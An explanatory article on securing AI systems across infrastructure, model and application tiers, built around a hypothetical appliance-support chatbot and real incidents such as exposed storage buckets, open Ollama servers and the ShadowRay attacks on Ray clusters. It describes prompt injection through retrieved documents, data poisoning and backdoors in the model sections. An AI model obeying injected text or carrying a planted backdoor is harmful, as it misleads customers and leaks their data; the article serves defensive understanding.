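# Security of AI systems layer by layer: how ordinary cyber threats reach infrastructure, models and applications

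## The parts of an AI system and the threats they face

The security of AI systems is the branch of computer security that protects machine-learning models, and the machines and software around them, against theft, tampering, misuse and disruption. It draws on ordinary cybersecurity, which covers passwords, servers and networks, and on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how a model learns from data and responds to input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on models published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that the damage from such an attack may depend on weaknesses in the infrastructure as well as on the model itself. A model is a large file of numbers that a computer has to store, load and use to answer requests, so it is exposed to long-established methods of breaking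 into computers.

For example, a company that sells household appliances might have a support assistant on its website. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece, writes the replies to customers' questions. The company started from a model that anyone may download and trained it further on its own past support conversations. It has no suitable processors for inference, which means running a trained model to get an answer, so it pays another company, an inference provider, to run the model. The assistant's documents and the rest of its software are in an account that the company rents from a cloud company, which also rents machines to the inference provider.

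### One question, from the browser to the logs

When a customer asks a chatbot whether the warranty covers a leaking dishwasher, the question first goes to the application behind the chat window. On the way, it crosses a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. Anyone on the internet can type into the window, so the application must treat the text as untrusted and establish who the customer is before showing any order history. The application also holds the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that customers do not see. The chatbot in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) has similar parts, including a system prompt that sets its persona and permissions and a search component that retrieves material such as product FAQs and policy documents. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented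 generation, which means looking up documents and giving them to the model with the question.

According to *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (2026), search software usually converts the question into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares this vector with those computed earlier for the passages in the document store and returns the closest matches. In the dishwasher example, these might be two paragraphs of the warranty and a page of the manual.

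Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, single out two trust boundaries in this part of the system. One is where outside documents enter the store, and the other is where retrieved passages enter the prompt, the full text that the model receives. If a parts supplier sends the company its manuals, for example, anyone who can alter a manual can place text in the store. That text stays there and can be retrieved for any customer who asks a related question. Of the 38 attacks that Nouyep and colleagues catalogued from the research literature, 12 come in with documents. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the uncertain origin of retrieved text and its mixing with the developer's own instructions among the trust problems that document search creates.

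The application now combines the system prompt, passages and question into one prompt and sends it to the inference provider with an API key, a credential that lets a program use a service and identifies the account to bill. The request crosses a boundary between two companies here. The provider can check the key but cannot independently tell who sent the request, so it cannot distinguish the appliance company from anyone else with a copy of the key.

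At the provider, an inference server accepts the request and passes it to a graphics processor (GPU) whose memory holds the model. The server belongs to a cluster, a group of machines managed as one, often with Kubernetes. The program that serves the model runs in a container, which isolates it from other programs on the machine, although they all share the kernel, the core of the operating system. If another customer's container runs on the same machine, there is a trust boundary inside that machine. *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* notes that most published designs assume a GPU cluster reached over a fast network. This assumption fails where regulated data must stay at a particular site.

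The model's reply returns to the application, where there is reason to handle it as cautiously as the user's question. Vassilev and colleagues warn that software may insert a model's output into a web page, or use it to build a command that runs with no human check. If the assistant can open a repair ticket or issue a refund, a manipulated reply can trigger either action.

Finally, both companies may log the question, the passages and the reply to trace faults and settle bills. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy and Chalapathi, 2026) lists query logs, the search index and the assembled prompt among the places where sensitive information can leak. Staff with no access to the customer database may well have access to the logs. In the example, the company also trains the next version of its model on old conversations from the logs. What a stranger types today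 can therefore affect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that, with the model's architecture, determine what it does.

### Three tiers, and other ways of counting

These parts fall into three tiers. The infrastructure tier is the processors, servers, networks, storage and cloud accounts used to train and run a model. The model tier is the model's weights and files, the data that shaped them, and the resulting behaviour. The application tier is the software around the model that takes input, fetches data, calls tools and returns output. In the example, the GPU, the cluster and the log storage are infrastructure. The weights and the old support conversations belong to the model tier, and the chat window, the document search and the link to the order database belong to the application tier.

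Dividing an AI system into three layers is a convention. Walden and Lynch (2025), in *The AI Tech Stack*, a primer for policymakers from the institute of the investment firm Paladin, count five: governance, application, infrastructure, model and data. (A sequel, Paladin Global Institute's *AI Tech Stack Governance Primer* (2026), covers the governance layer.) Walden and Lynch consider data and model the most important layers to get right, and observe that many organisations already benefit from cloud companies' strong protection of infrastructure. However, cloud companies are responsible for protecting only part of the infrastructure layer.

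The lines between layers are arbitrary, as shown by where each scheme puts the file of model weights. Google's *SAIF risk map components*, part of the company's security framework for AI, divides a system into data, infrastructure, model and application, and lists the model and its storage under separate headings. Microsoft has three layers (platform, application and usage) and puts the weights in the platform layer with the machines. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) uses five levels (data, software, storage, system and network) and puts models on the data level, with passwords and cryptographic keys. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) uses seven layers for agents, which are systems that plan and act through tools. It places trained weights in the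 foundation layer but counts a model file obtained from outside as part of the surrounding "ecosystem", and it excludes the physical security of hardware. The security vendor Sophos comes closest to the three tiers used here, dividing a system into infrastructure, interface and model.

A primer for policymakers needs a governance layer. The three tiers leave governance out because they cover only what an intruder can break into, though a bad policy can also do damage.

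Data and credentials cross all of these divisions. The dishwasher question passed through the application, the memory of a GPU and two sets of logs, and may later enter a training set. The API key is stored in the application's settings and gives access to the provider's service, with charges billed to an account. A more powerful cloud credential might give access to the document store, the logs and a stored copy of the weights. Walden and Lynch similarly point out that a poisoned training set can corrupt a model and then the applications that depend on it.

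Chu goes further and offers a proof that a control confined to one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The proof assumes that the layers have no content in common, so the result holds almost by definition, but layers in real systems share credentials and logs. The practical advice still holds without the theorem, since a filter on the chat window will not detect that somebody has swapped the weights file.

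### What an attack can damage

Security engineers usually describe harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *CIA Triad* takes its definitions of these terms from a NIST publication. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see information, and integrity means that nobody can improperly change or destroy it. NIST's *availability* entry defines availability as "timely and reliable access to and use of information". If the assistant shows one customer another's address, confidentiality has failed. A doctored warranty page is a failure of integrity, and a crashed inference server is a failure of availability.

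Integrity covers more for a model than for a file. Vassilev and colleagues describe an integrity violation as an attacker forcing a system to work against its intended purpose and produce what the attacker wants. An assistant that gives false repair advice because of a planted passage fits this description even if its weights are intact. Vassilev and colleagues also add a fourth aim for attackers, misuse, which means bypassing the owner's technical restrictions, for instance to extract harmful text from an assistant meant for dishwashers.

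Views differ on how much availability matters. Chu marks integrity as the main goal of attacks at every layer of an agent and treats availability as a rare concern, arguing that attackers seldom target agents with denial of service. Foundjem and colleagues found that denial of service was among the most frequent kinds of vulnerability in the 854 machine-learning code repositories in their data. Chu classified research on agents, while Foundjem's group examined flaws in the underlying code. An assistant can therefore inherit an availability problem from a library even if nobody attacks the assistant itself.

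### Ordinary threats

Six threats to the support assistant would be just as familiar to a bank or a hospital.

A credential is a password, key or token that proves the right to use a system, and an attacker who steals one can log in as its owner without exploiting a software flaw. If the credential gives access to a model service, the attacker can run language models at the victim's expense, which is called LLMjacking. Misconfiguration means that someone set up working software incorrectly, for example by making a storage folder publicly readable.

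An unpatched flaw is an error in software or firmware that the operator has not yet fixed, often even though the maker has already released a patch. A network is too open when anyone on the internet can reach a service meant for a few internal machines. Weak barriers inside the network then let an intruder spread easily from the first compromised machine to others, which is called lateral movement.

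A supply chain attack reaches victims through software, data or services they rely on, and the victims often install the harmful part themselves. A denial-of-service attack makes a system unusable, typically by flooding or crashing it. An attacker can also overload a model with fewer requests if each one requires an unusual amount of computation.

Most figures on how often attackers use these routes cover breaches in general. Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, putting this route ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in 19 years. The share was 20% in the previous edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. The incidents in the 2026 edition date from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so they predate the most capable current models.

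The ranking also depends on whether one counts only the first step of a breach or every step. Passwork, a vendor with an interest in the subject, reads the same report as showing that misuse of credentials was the first recorded step in 13% of breaches but played a part at some stage in 39%. On those numbers, a company that patches quickly but neglects the security of its credentials has dealt with the most common way in, but is still exposed to a method intruders often use once inside.

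Foundjem and colleagues match weaknesses to the parts of a system where they tend to occur, such as weak authentication in storage and unpatched firmware in servers. The table does something similar for the support assistant, with one typical result in each cell.

| Threat | Infrastructure tier | Model tier | Application tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Control of the cloud account and its processors | A copy of the weights, or a substitute in their place | Customers' conversations; model use on the company's bill |
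| Misconfiguration | Logs that anyone can read | Training conversations that outsiders can edit | An assistant that can look up any customer's orders |
| Unpatched flaw | A foothold on a server and a start for lateral movement | Access to weights in the memory of the inference server | Control of the web application and the keys it holds |
| Open network | A cluster's control panel within reach of the internet | Free, unlimited queries to the model | A document store that strangers can search directly |
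| Supply chain attack | A harmful package that collects passwords | A downloaded model with hidden behaviour | A library that copies every question and reply |
| Denial of service | Exhausted processors or a very large bill | Replies too slow to be useful | No support chat for customers |

The threats in the left-hand column are old, but attackers stand to gain something different in each of the other columns. In the model column, the gains include a way to alter what the system will tell people later, which an ordinary website does not have.

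### Threats specific to models

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as an instruction. It can come directly from the user or indirectly through something the application fetches, such as the supplier's manual. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. They compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form is run as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but a language model receives the system prompt, manual and question as one stream of text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* advises against relying on the model to distinguish instructions from data by formatting alone.

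Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The appliance company trains on support chats, which makes poisoning easier for outsiders, since anyone can open a chat and plant false statements in it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger; the model's other answers look normal. An attacker can introduce a backdoor by poisoning the data or by changing the weights directly. For the company, a backdoor could therefore come from its own support chats or from the public model it started with.

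In model extraction, an attacker sends many queries and uses the replies to learn about the model's architecture or weights, or to train a substitute that behaves similarly. Vassilev and colleagues report research showing that this method cannot produce an exact copy, and that even a functionally equivalent one is computationally prohibitive in general. However, an imperfect imitation can still be good enough to sell or to practise attacks on. Extraction is also often a step towards other attacks, which become more powerful once the attacker knows the weights. An intruder with a stolen credential may be able to copy the weights file directly, without sending any queries.

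In training data extraction, an attacker chooses prompts that make a model reproduce text from its training set, which here might be an old complaint containing a name and address. A related attack, membership inference, establishes only whether a given record was in the set. One defence is differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much a model's output can reveal about any single record. It protects the training data, but Vassilev and colleagues stress that it gives no guarantee against extraction of the model itself.

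Foundjem and colleagues contrast traditional attacks with attacks on machine learning in a table. Traditional attacks require skill with operating systems and networks, and defenders use firewalls and patches against them. Attacks on machine learning also require knowledge of data science, and defenders use methods such as adversarial training, in which developers train a model on hostile inputs so that it resists them. The contrast fits extraction and some kinds of poisoning, but it fits prompt injection poorly because an attacker can write a malicious prompt in plain English.

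### Who secures which part

A company that runs everything in its own data centre has to secure all of it. According to Microsoft's general guidance, when the company moves to the cloud, some security duties pass to the cloud provider and the rest stay with the company, an arrangement called shared responsibility. The split depends on whether the company buys a finished application, a platform to build on, or bare machines.

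CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) describes how suppliers and customers divide responsibility for securing AI systems. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is a project of the standards body OASIS Open. If the appliance company had bought a finished assistant, the supplier would secure the application, the model and the machines. The company would still decide which data goes in, configure the product and train its staff. When a customer rents bare machines, the cloud company secures the computing hardware, storage and networks. The customer is responsible for nearly everything above them, including the operating system, the serving software, the monitoring and the safety of the model.

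The appliance company in the example falls between these cases. It must secure the application it built, along with its documents, training conversations and API key. The inference provider secures the inference servers, the gateway that checks keys, and some basic filters on input and output. The cloud company secures the hardware and networks under both. The inference provider is therefore a customer of the cloud company and a supplier to the appliance company. If it leaves a server unpatched, the appliance company cannot see or repair the flaw.

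CoSAI describes a case very similar to the example, in which a prompt injection gets a customer-facing chatbot to expose personal information from a connected database. The model's maker is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud or platform provider is responsible for the isolation between customers that limits the damage. The application's developer is responsible for the input checks and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the deploying organisation for deciding what the chatbot could reach and for responding to the incident. The appliance company is both developer and deployer, so it holds the two duties that most directly affect whether the data leaks.

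The framework's guiding principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, but its table lists responsibility for documents retrieved on a rented platform as "Shared". Outside text enters the prompt through these documents, so a company using such a platform would do well to assume that the responsibility is its own.

The cloud companies' published positions also vary. Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for the full application stack of its finished Copilot products and shares responsibility with customers for model design, tuning and integration on its Azure AI platform. It advises organisations to start with finished products such as these because they leave the customer the least to secure. According to CoSAI, the customer gives up, among other things, insight into the model's behaviour and independence from the supplier's safety systems in return. CoSAI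 also noted in May 2026 that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had published no shared responsibility model for AI.

Even when duties are divided, CoSAI leaves it to contracts and the law to settle who pays for a failure, and it recommends that customers write remedies into their agreements with each supplier. The end customer may hold only the company named on the website responsible. When an airline's chatbot misstated its bereavement policy, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and made it pay the passenger $812.02.

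## Open storage: leaked chat logs and writable model files

In October 2026 Cybernews, a news site with its own security researchers, reported finding a storage bucket that anyone on the internet could open. A bucket is a top-level folder in storage that a company rents from a cloud provider. This one was on Microsoft's Azure cloud and belonged to 302.ai, which sells access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models through a single service. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the bucket held 17.6 million files totaling 22.72 terabytes.

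Images, videos and audio made up about 22.3 terabytes of this. The small remainder included more than 144,000 chat logs, which recorded the prompt, the reply, the model used, the time and the cost. Some contained home addresses, dates of birth and contact details that users had probably typed in themselves. The remainder also included more than 26,000 ZIP archives of conversations and attached files, as well as documents that people seemed to have uploaded for private analysis.

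Some of the logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer, which Cybernews did not name. Much as with the appliance company described earlier, customers thought they were writing to a shop, but a supplier they had probably never heard of kept the conversations. The logs were exposed in 302.ai's own storage, so they are not evidence of a breach at the companies whose models 302.ai offers.

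302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews contacted it. Cybernews did not know why the bucket was open but thought it was probably an accident, and it found no evidence that criminals had copied anything. That is only mildly reassuring, because an outside researcher can't tell who else has accessed an open bucket. Only the owner's access records could show that, if the owner kept any.

### How storage becomes public

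A storage service checks each request against a set of permissions. Read permission lets someone download files, list permission lets them see which files exist, and write permission lets them add or replace files. Someone with only read permission has to know or guess a file's address. Cybernews could count the files in the 302.ai bucket and sort them by type, which suggests the bucket also allowed listing.

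The simplest mistake is to make a private bucket publicly readable. Public buckets have legitimate uses, such as serving website images and publishing research datasets. WotNot, which provides chatbots to other businesses, left 346,381 files, including passports, medical records and CVs, in an open Google Cloud bucket. TechRadar's *AI chatbot builder leaks hundreds of thousands of records online* reported that the files stayed open for more than two months after the first warning. In a statement quoted in Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files*, WotNot said it had changed the bucket's policies for "a specific use case" and had not properly checked who could then reach the files. Customers on its enterprise plan had private storage.

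This mistake is not specific to AI. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Tigerfish Exposed Police Transcripts in a Public S3 Bucket* that the transcription company Tigerfish had exposed police interview transcripts and body-camera footage in a public Amazon bucket.

Storage set to private can also leak through an access link that its owner has shared. On Azure, such a link contains a shared access signature (SAS) token, which specifies the files it covers, what the holder may do with them and when the permission ends. The token is signed with a secret key. Azure checks this signature but not the identity of the person using the link, so anyone who has the link gets the access the token allows.

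In July 2020 Microsoft's AI researchers put a link of this kind in a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, so that others could download image-recognition models. The cloud-security company Wiz found it in June 2023 while scanning the internet for badly configured storage. The link should have covered only the models, but according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, it covered the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data. These files included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. The link was due to expire in October 2021, but an update to the repository extended it to October 2051.

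Microsoft cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it. Microsoft (2023) stated that the incident had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It mentioned the backups and the messages but not the passwords and keys that Wiz found in them. It also disclosed that its scanner had detected the link but that the alert had been marked as a false positive. CPO Magazine's *Data Leak by Microsoft AI Researchers Exposes 38TB of Private Internal Data* pointed out that Microsoft did not address whether anyone else had used the link in the three years it was public.

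Microsoft said that the SAS feature had no flaw and that an employee had used it carelessly. It advises customers to limit each link to the fewest files and actions possible, and to let it expire within an hour. Wiz objects to the design of the account SAS, the type of token used in this case. Users create these tokens on their own computers, so Azure has no record of them. An administrator can cancel one only by replacing the account's key, which breaks every other link signed with that key. Wiz therefore advises against using account SAS tokens to share files with outsiders.

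Wiz's objection is strong, although the company sells tools for finding exposed storage and so benefits if the problem looks serious. A one-hour limit suits an application that fetches a file for a user, but not a link in a repository's instructions, which has to work whenever a reader arrives. Wiz also recommends a separate storage account for anything shared externally. If Microsoft's researchers had used one, an over-broad link would have revealed only files they meant to publish, although outsiders could still have altered them.

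A database left on the internet without a password is a third kind of exposure. In late January 2025, Wiz examined the public-facing systems of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model was then drawing worldwide attention, and within minutes found a database that required no login. It contained more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January, with chat histories and API keys in plain text. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database, and Fortune (2025) reported the exposure that week.

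Vyro AI, which makes the image generator ImagineArt and several chatbots, made a similar mistake with an Elasticsearch server, a database for searching large amounts of data. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) describes the server as unprotected. It kept only several days of logs at a time, but *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*, from Today's General Counsel, reports that search engines had indexed it as early as February, months before the disclosure. The logs included the tokens that keep users signed in, so a stranger could have taken over accounts as well as read conversations.

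A login requirement does not protect data if anyone can create an account. Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' questions to various language models, kept its data on Firebase, Google's platform for building mobile apps. The app's Firebase configuration let anyone register as an "authenticated" user and access the data. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reported that an independent researcher known as Harry gained access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. The app's maker, Codeway, reportedly fixed the problem within hours of hearing about it in January 2026. Harry then tested 200 iPhone apps and found the same flaw in 103 of them, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*.

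### Read access and write access

Most reports of open storage describe a loss of confidentiality, meaning that strangers could read the files. The harm can spread to other systems if those files contain credentials. The computer backups in Microsoft's storage account contained passwords to other Microsoft services, and DeepSeek's logs contained API keys. An intruder can use a working credential on a system that its owner configured correctly, and may gain write access there even if the original leak was read-only. Microsoft's *Inside the attack chain* (2025), a study of attacks on Azure storage, warns in particular about storage keys left in source code, because such a key may allow its holder to read, write and delete everything in the account.

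The Microsoft link put the integrity of the models at risk because its token allowed "full control" where read-only access would have been enough. Anyone with the link could have replaced the models in the account. Instructions in the repository had users download a model file and load it with a script. Because the file's format can run code as it loads, an intruder could have used it to break into the computers of people who trusted Microsoft's name. Wiz presents this as a possibility, and neither company reported that anyone had tampered with the models.

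An intruder can also do harm without hiding code in the model file, by replacing the weights with a version that contains a backdoor. If the bucket holds training data, the intruder can poison that instead. SQ Magazine's summary of how attackers abuse Azure storage lists poisoned datasets among the files they upload to exposed accounts. An outsider who tries to poison training data through a chat window must get past any filters the company applies to new conversations, but someone who can write to the training bucket may be able to add examples after that filtering.

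Wiz reported that the DeepSeek database also allowed full control over database operations, which would include changing or deleting records. For ethical reasons, Wiz's researchers only looked at what the database contained and did not test this by altering anything. An intruder with such control could delete log entries that recorded the intrusion.

After a read exposure, the owner has to close the storage, replace every credential it contained and tell the people whose data was in it. After a write exposure, the owner must also work out which files are still genuine, by comparing them with an old copy in a separate account or with a record of each file's cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does). Hive Pro's *Critical Cloud Threat* recommends immutability policies, which block changes to a file, and soft delete, which keeps deleted data so that the owner can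 restore it. Neither setting can retrieve an altered model that people have already downloaded.

### Why AI services accumulate secrets

A chat log contains whatever users decided to type, so its owner cannot easily tell which of 144,000 conversations need stronger protection without reading them. In a shop's customer database, by contrast, addresses and phone numbers have their own fields, and the designers know roughly how sensitive each field is. Attached files make chat logs even harder to assess, because a user who wants a summary of a contract uploads the entire contract.

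Software also puts secrets into prompts. *“中转站6TB”泄露* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, explains that a coding agent asked to fix a bug may send the model source code, cloud settings and a configuration file containing passwords. If the request goes through a relay, a service like 302.ai that passes requests from users to model providers, the relay has to decrypt it to forward it and charge for it. Web encryption keeps out eavesdroppers in transit, but the relay can read the full text. The article concerns an unconfirmed claim, then circulating among Chinese engineers, that a researcher had found credentials for 26 organisations, including Huawei and Xiaomi, in about 6 terabytes of relay data. Its explanation of what a relay can see doesn't depend on that claim. Inference providers see the same text, and *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports thefts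 of prompts from them.

Companies need logs to trace faults, settle bills and investigate attacks. Krebs on Security (2024) described attackers who used organisations' stolen Amazon credentials to access language models. Amazon's logs leave out prompts and replies by default, and none of the victims had turned on full logging, so they could not see what the attackers had asked for. With full logging they could have seen the requests, but they would also have had another store of conversations to protect.

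A company can reduce this conflict by storing billing records separately from conversations. To calculate a bill, it needs the account, the time and the number of tokens (the pieces of text by which providers charge), but not the conversation. It could then keep the billing records for years and delete the conversations after a few weeks, or whatever period its investigators needed. In the 302.ai logs, costs and conversations were in the same files.

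A company can only delete chat data fully if it knows where all the copies are. Vyro AI's exposed logs came from both its live service and its development systems, which often have weaker protection because staff regard them as temporary. Developers like to test new versions of a chatbot on real conversations because invented ones rarely contain the misspellings and odd requests of actual customers. The appliance company in the running example would also have copied its support chats into a training set. A customer's address might then be in the original log, a test file and the training data, possibly in three buckets with different permissions. Deleting all three copies would still not change the weights of a model already trained on the address.

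### What encryption at rest prevents

Cloud companies often advertise that they encrypt stored data. Joshua Berkowitz's *Azure Blob Storage Security* lists 256-bit AES, a standard and very strong cipher, among the protections of the Azure service that 302.ai and Microsoft's researchers used. With this protection, called encryption at rest, the service encrypts a file before writing it to disk and decrypts it when a permitted request arrives. A thief who stole a disk from the data centre could not read the data on it.

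Encryption at rest does not protect files in a public bucket, because a stranger requests them through the storage service instead of reading the disk directly. The permissions allow the request, so the service decrypts the file and sends it. The same happens with an over-broad access link, and a database without a password returns readable text to anyone who queries it. In all these cases the encryption works as intended, but the owner has given permission to the wrong people.

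A company can instead encrypt files itself before uploading them and keep the key elsewhere, so that visitors to an open bucket would download data they could not read. This suits backups and old logs, which few programs need to open. It is less practical for a live log database, because staff have to search the text, and it makes no sense for a model meant for public use. Encryption at rest does not protect a published model from tampering. If an intruder with a full-control link replaces the file, the storage service encrypts the replacement and delivers it to the next person who downloads the model.

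## Model servers and clusters left open to the internet

In September 2026, researchers at Mysterium VPN, which sells private internet connections, counted 36,769 AI endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests) that anyone online could reach. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reported that only 2% of them had an HTTP authentication gate, meaning that the server responds to a web request with a prompt for credentials. Open storage lets strangers read or change files. An open model server also lets them use the owner's processors, and some clusters will run any program a stranger sends.

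Some of the other 98% may also have restricted access, because many web applications have their own login page, which a check for HTTP authentication can miss.

### What a scan can count

IPv4, the older internet addressing system, has about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a scanner to try them all. At each address, the scanner tries numbered ports, the channels on which programs wait for connections. If a program answers, the scanner sends a harmless request and compares the reply with the typical replies of known software. Companies, governments and researchers use the results to fix weaknesses and find machines that attackers control, according to *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the measurement firm of that name.

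An open port doesn't show which program is using it, because any program can listen on any port. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) therefore counts a language-model server as exposed only if its replies identify both the program and a model. The study covered IPv6, the newer internet address system, which has too many addresses to try one by one. It confirmed one open server running Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own hardware. But it looked mainly at routers and gateways, which rarely run language models, so the result is weak evidence of how many such servers are exposed across IPv6.

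The security company Intruder sent "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% responded without requiring a login. The rest may have required one or listed a model that would not load.

Even a login may not protect a server. In September 2026, Wiz tested 3,074 exposed gateways running LiteLLM, software that forwards a company's requests to various model providers and stores its API keys for those providers. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026), 294 accepted an example administrator key. A scan that checked only whether a gateway required a login would have counted them as protected.

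Counts of open Ollama servers range from 12,269 to 175,108, and much of the gap comes from how long the researchers looked. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gives the lower figure, for servers that needed no login in February 2026. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and Censys, gives the higher one, which includes every address seen in 293 days. Of those addresses, 36% appeared only once, while a steady core of 23,000 accounted for most of the sightings. Some may be duplicates, since a home connection can change its address, causing the scanner to count the same computer again. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports more than 25,000 servers for April 2026, based on the search engine Shodan. The number reachable on an ordinary day was therefore probably in the low tens of thousands.

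Growth is even harder to measure. The same Shodan search had found only 1,139 Ollama servers in September 2025, but Shodan had since become better at recognising them. Censys found 267,915 servers with AI software of any kind in July 2026, up 63% from 164,088 in October 2025 (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*). An earlier preview of Censys's research gave 183,000 addresses for October 2025 and more than 294,000 for early 2026 (Geller, *The most vulnerable AI products are also some of the most commonly exposed online*). Comparing the preview figure for early 2026 with the final figure for July would suggest that exposure had fallen.

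Some of these servers are open on purpose. The largest group in Censys's July count, 113,926 servers, ran n8n, a tool that connects AI models to services such as Slack and Google Drive. An n8n server often has to accept messages from outside services, so its owner may want it reachable. It also stores credentials for those services, which makes it a valuable target. Censys could read the version number on 89% of the n8n servers, and 76% of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw. Other machines in a scan are decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. Censys notes that exposure alone does not prove that a system is vulnerable or that anyone has broken into it.

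### Ray and the ShadowRay campaigns

Ray, an open-source framework from the company Anyscale, spreads AI work over many machines. A user sends a program, called a job, to the cluster's main machine, and Ray divides the work among the others. For years Ray had no login of its own, so anyone who could reach the right port could run a program on the cluster.

The US National Vulnerability Database listed this as a flaw, CVE-2023-48022, in November 2023. The entry, *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), is labelled "Disputed" because Anyscale does not consider it a flaw. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), published two days after the listing, Anyscale said it had fixed four other reported bugs but that the missing login was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". Because Ray is meant to run whatever code its users send, Anyscale puts the security boundary outside the cluster and tells customers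 to keep untrusted machines away from the cluster. It had considered adding a login but feared that users would trust it too much and neglect to secure the surrounding network.

According to Wiz, attackers had been using the open job interface since September 2023, two months before the listing. The security company Oligo made the campaign public in March 2024 and called it ShadowRay. The intruders mined cryptocurrency on the clusters, stole passwords and other secrets, and copied data from running AI workloads.

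Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers, whereas Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API* (2024) counted only 315 affected hosts worldwide that month. The figures may be compatible, because an outside scan may detect only the one machine in each cluster that accepts jobs. Wiz describes hundreds of compromised clusters, each with hundreds or thousands of servers.

A new group began a larger campaign, possibly as early as September 2024, and Oligo discovered it in November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how the intruders used Ray's own scheduler to start their software on every machine in a cluster. This lateral movement required no further break-ins, because the scheduler normally distributes work across machines. The intruders' programs took about 60% of a cluster's processing power, which left enough for the owner's jobs to continue and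 made the theft harder to notice. They also shut down rival intruders' mining software.

One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The intruders used some clusters to search the internet for other open Ray servers to infect, and also used victims' machines for denial-of-service attacks. They distributed their software through the code-sharing site GitLab until it removed their account on 5 November, and had moved to GitHub by 10 November. GitHub blocked them a week later, but they had a new account within two hours.

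The intruders also took the password to a company's production database from a job's settings. Lumelsky and Elbaz found cloud credentials on other compromised machines. They also report that one server exposed a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. They say that the attackers could have stolen models, but do not show that anyone did.

Oligo's count of exposed Ray servers needs caution. Lumelsky and Elbaz put it at more than 200,000 in one place and more than 230,000 in another, and acknowledge that some were decoys. Yet a month earlier, in October 2025, Censys's total for all AI software was only 164,088. Either Censys left Ray out of its total or the two firms use very different criteria for counting Ray servers.

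### Was it a flaw?

Anyscale's account of how Ray works is correct. Ray is built to run its users' code, so it cannot distinguish a mining program from a training program, and no patch will change that. The LiteLLM gateways that accepted an example key also lend some support to Anyscale's fear of false confidence. But a login would have made a company with a misconfigured firewall much safer, because it controls who may send a job, whatever the job contains.

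Lumelsky and Elbaz object mainly to what happens when a vendor disputes a flaw. Security teams usually fix a flaw by installing a patched version, but no patched version of Ray existed, so a company could run the latest release and still be open to attack. Oligo has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells software that detects attacks on running programs, but the second campaign supports it.

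Anyscale gradually moved towards its critics' position. It initially described the behaviour as "a product feature", but in 2024 it released a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet, as VentureBeat reported. Ray 2.52 added an optional login based on a token, a secret that every machine and user of the cluster shares. Anyscale left the login off by default, which VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* recorded as a flaw in itself, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on by default for clusters on a single machine, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. The tokens never expire, and they are sent over the network in readable form unless the owner adds encryption.

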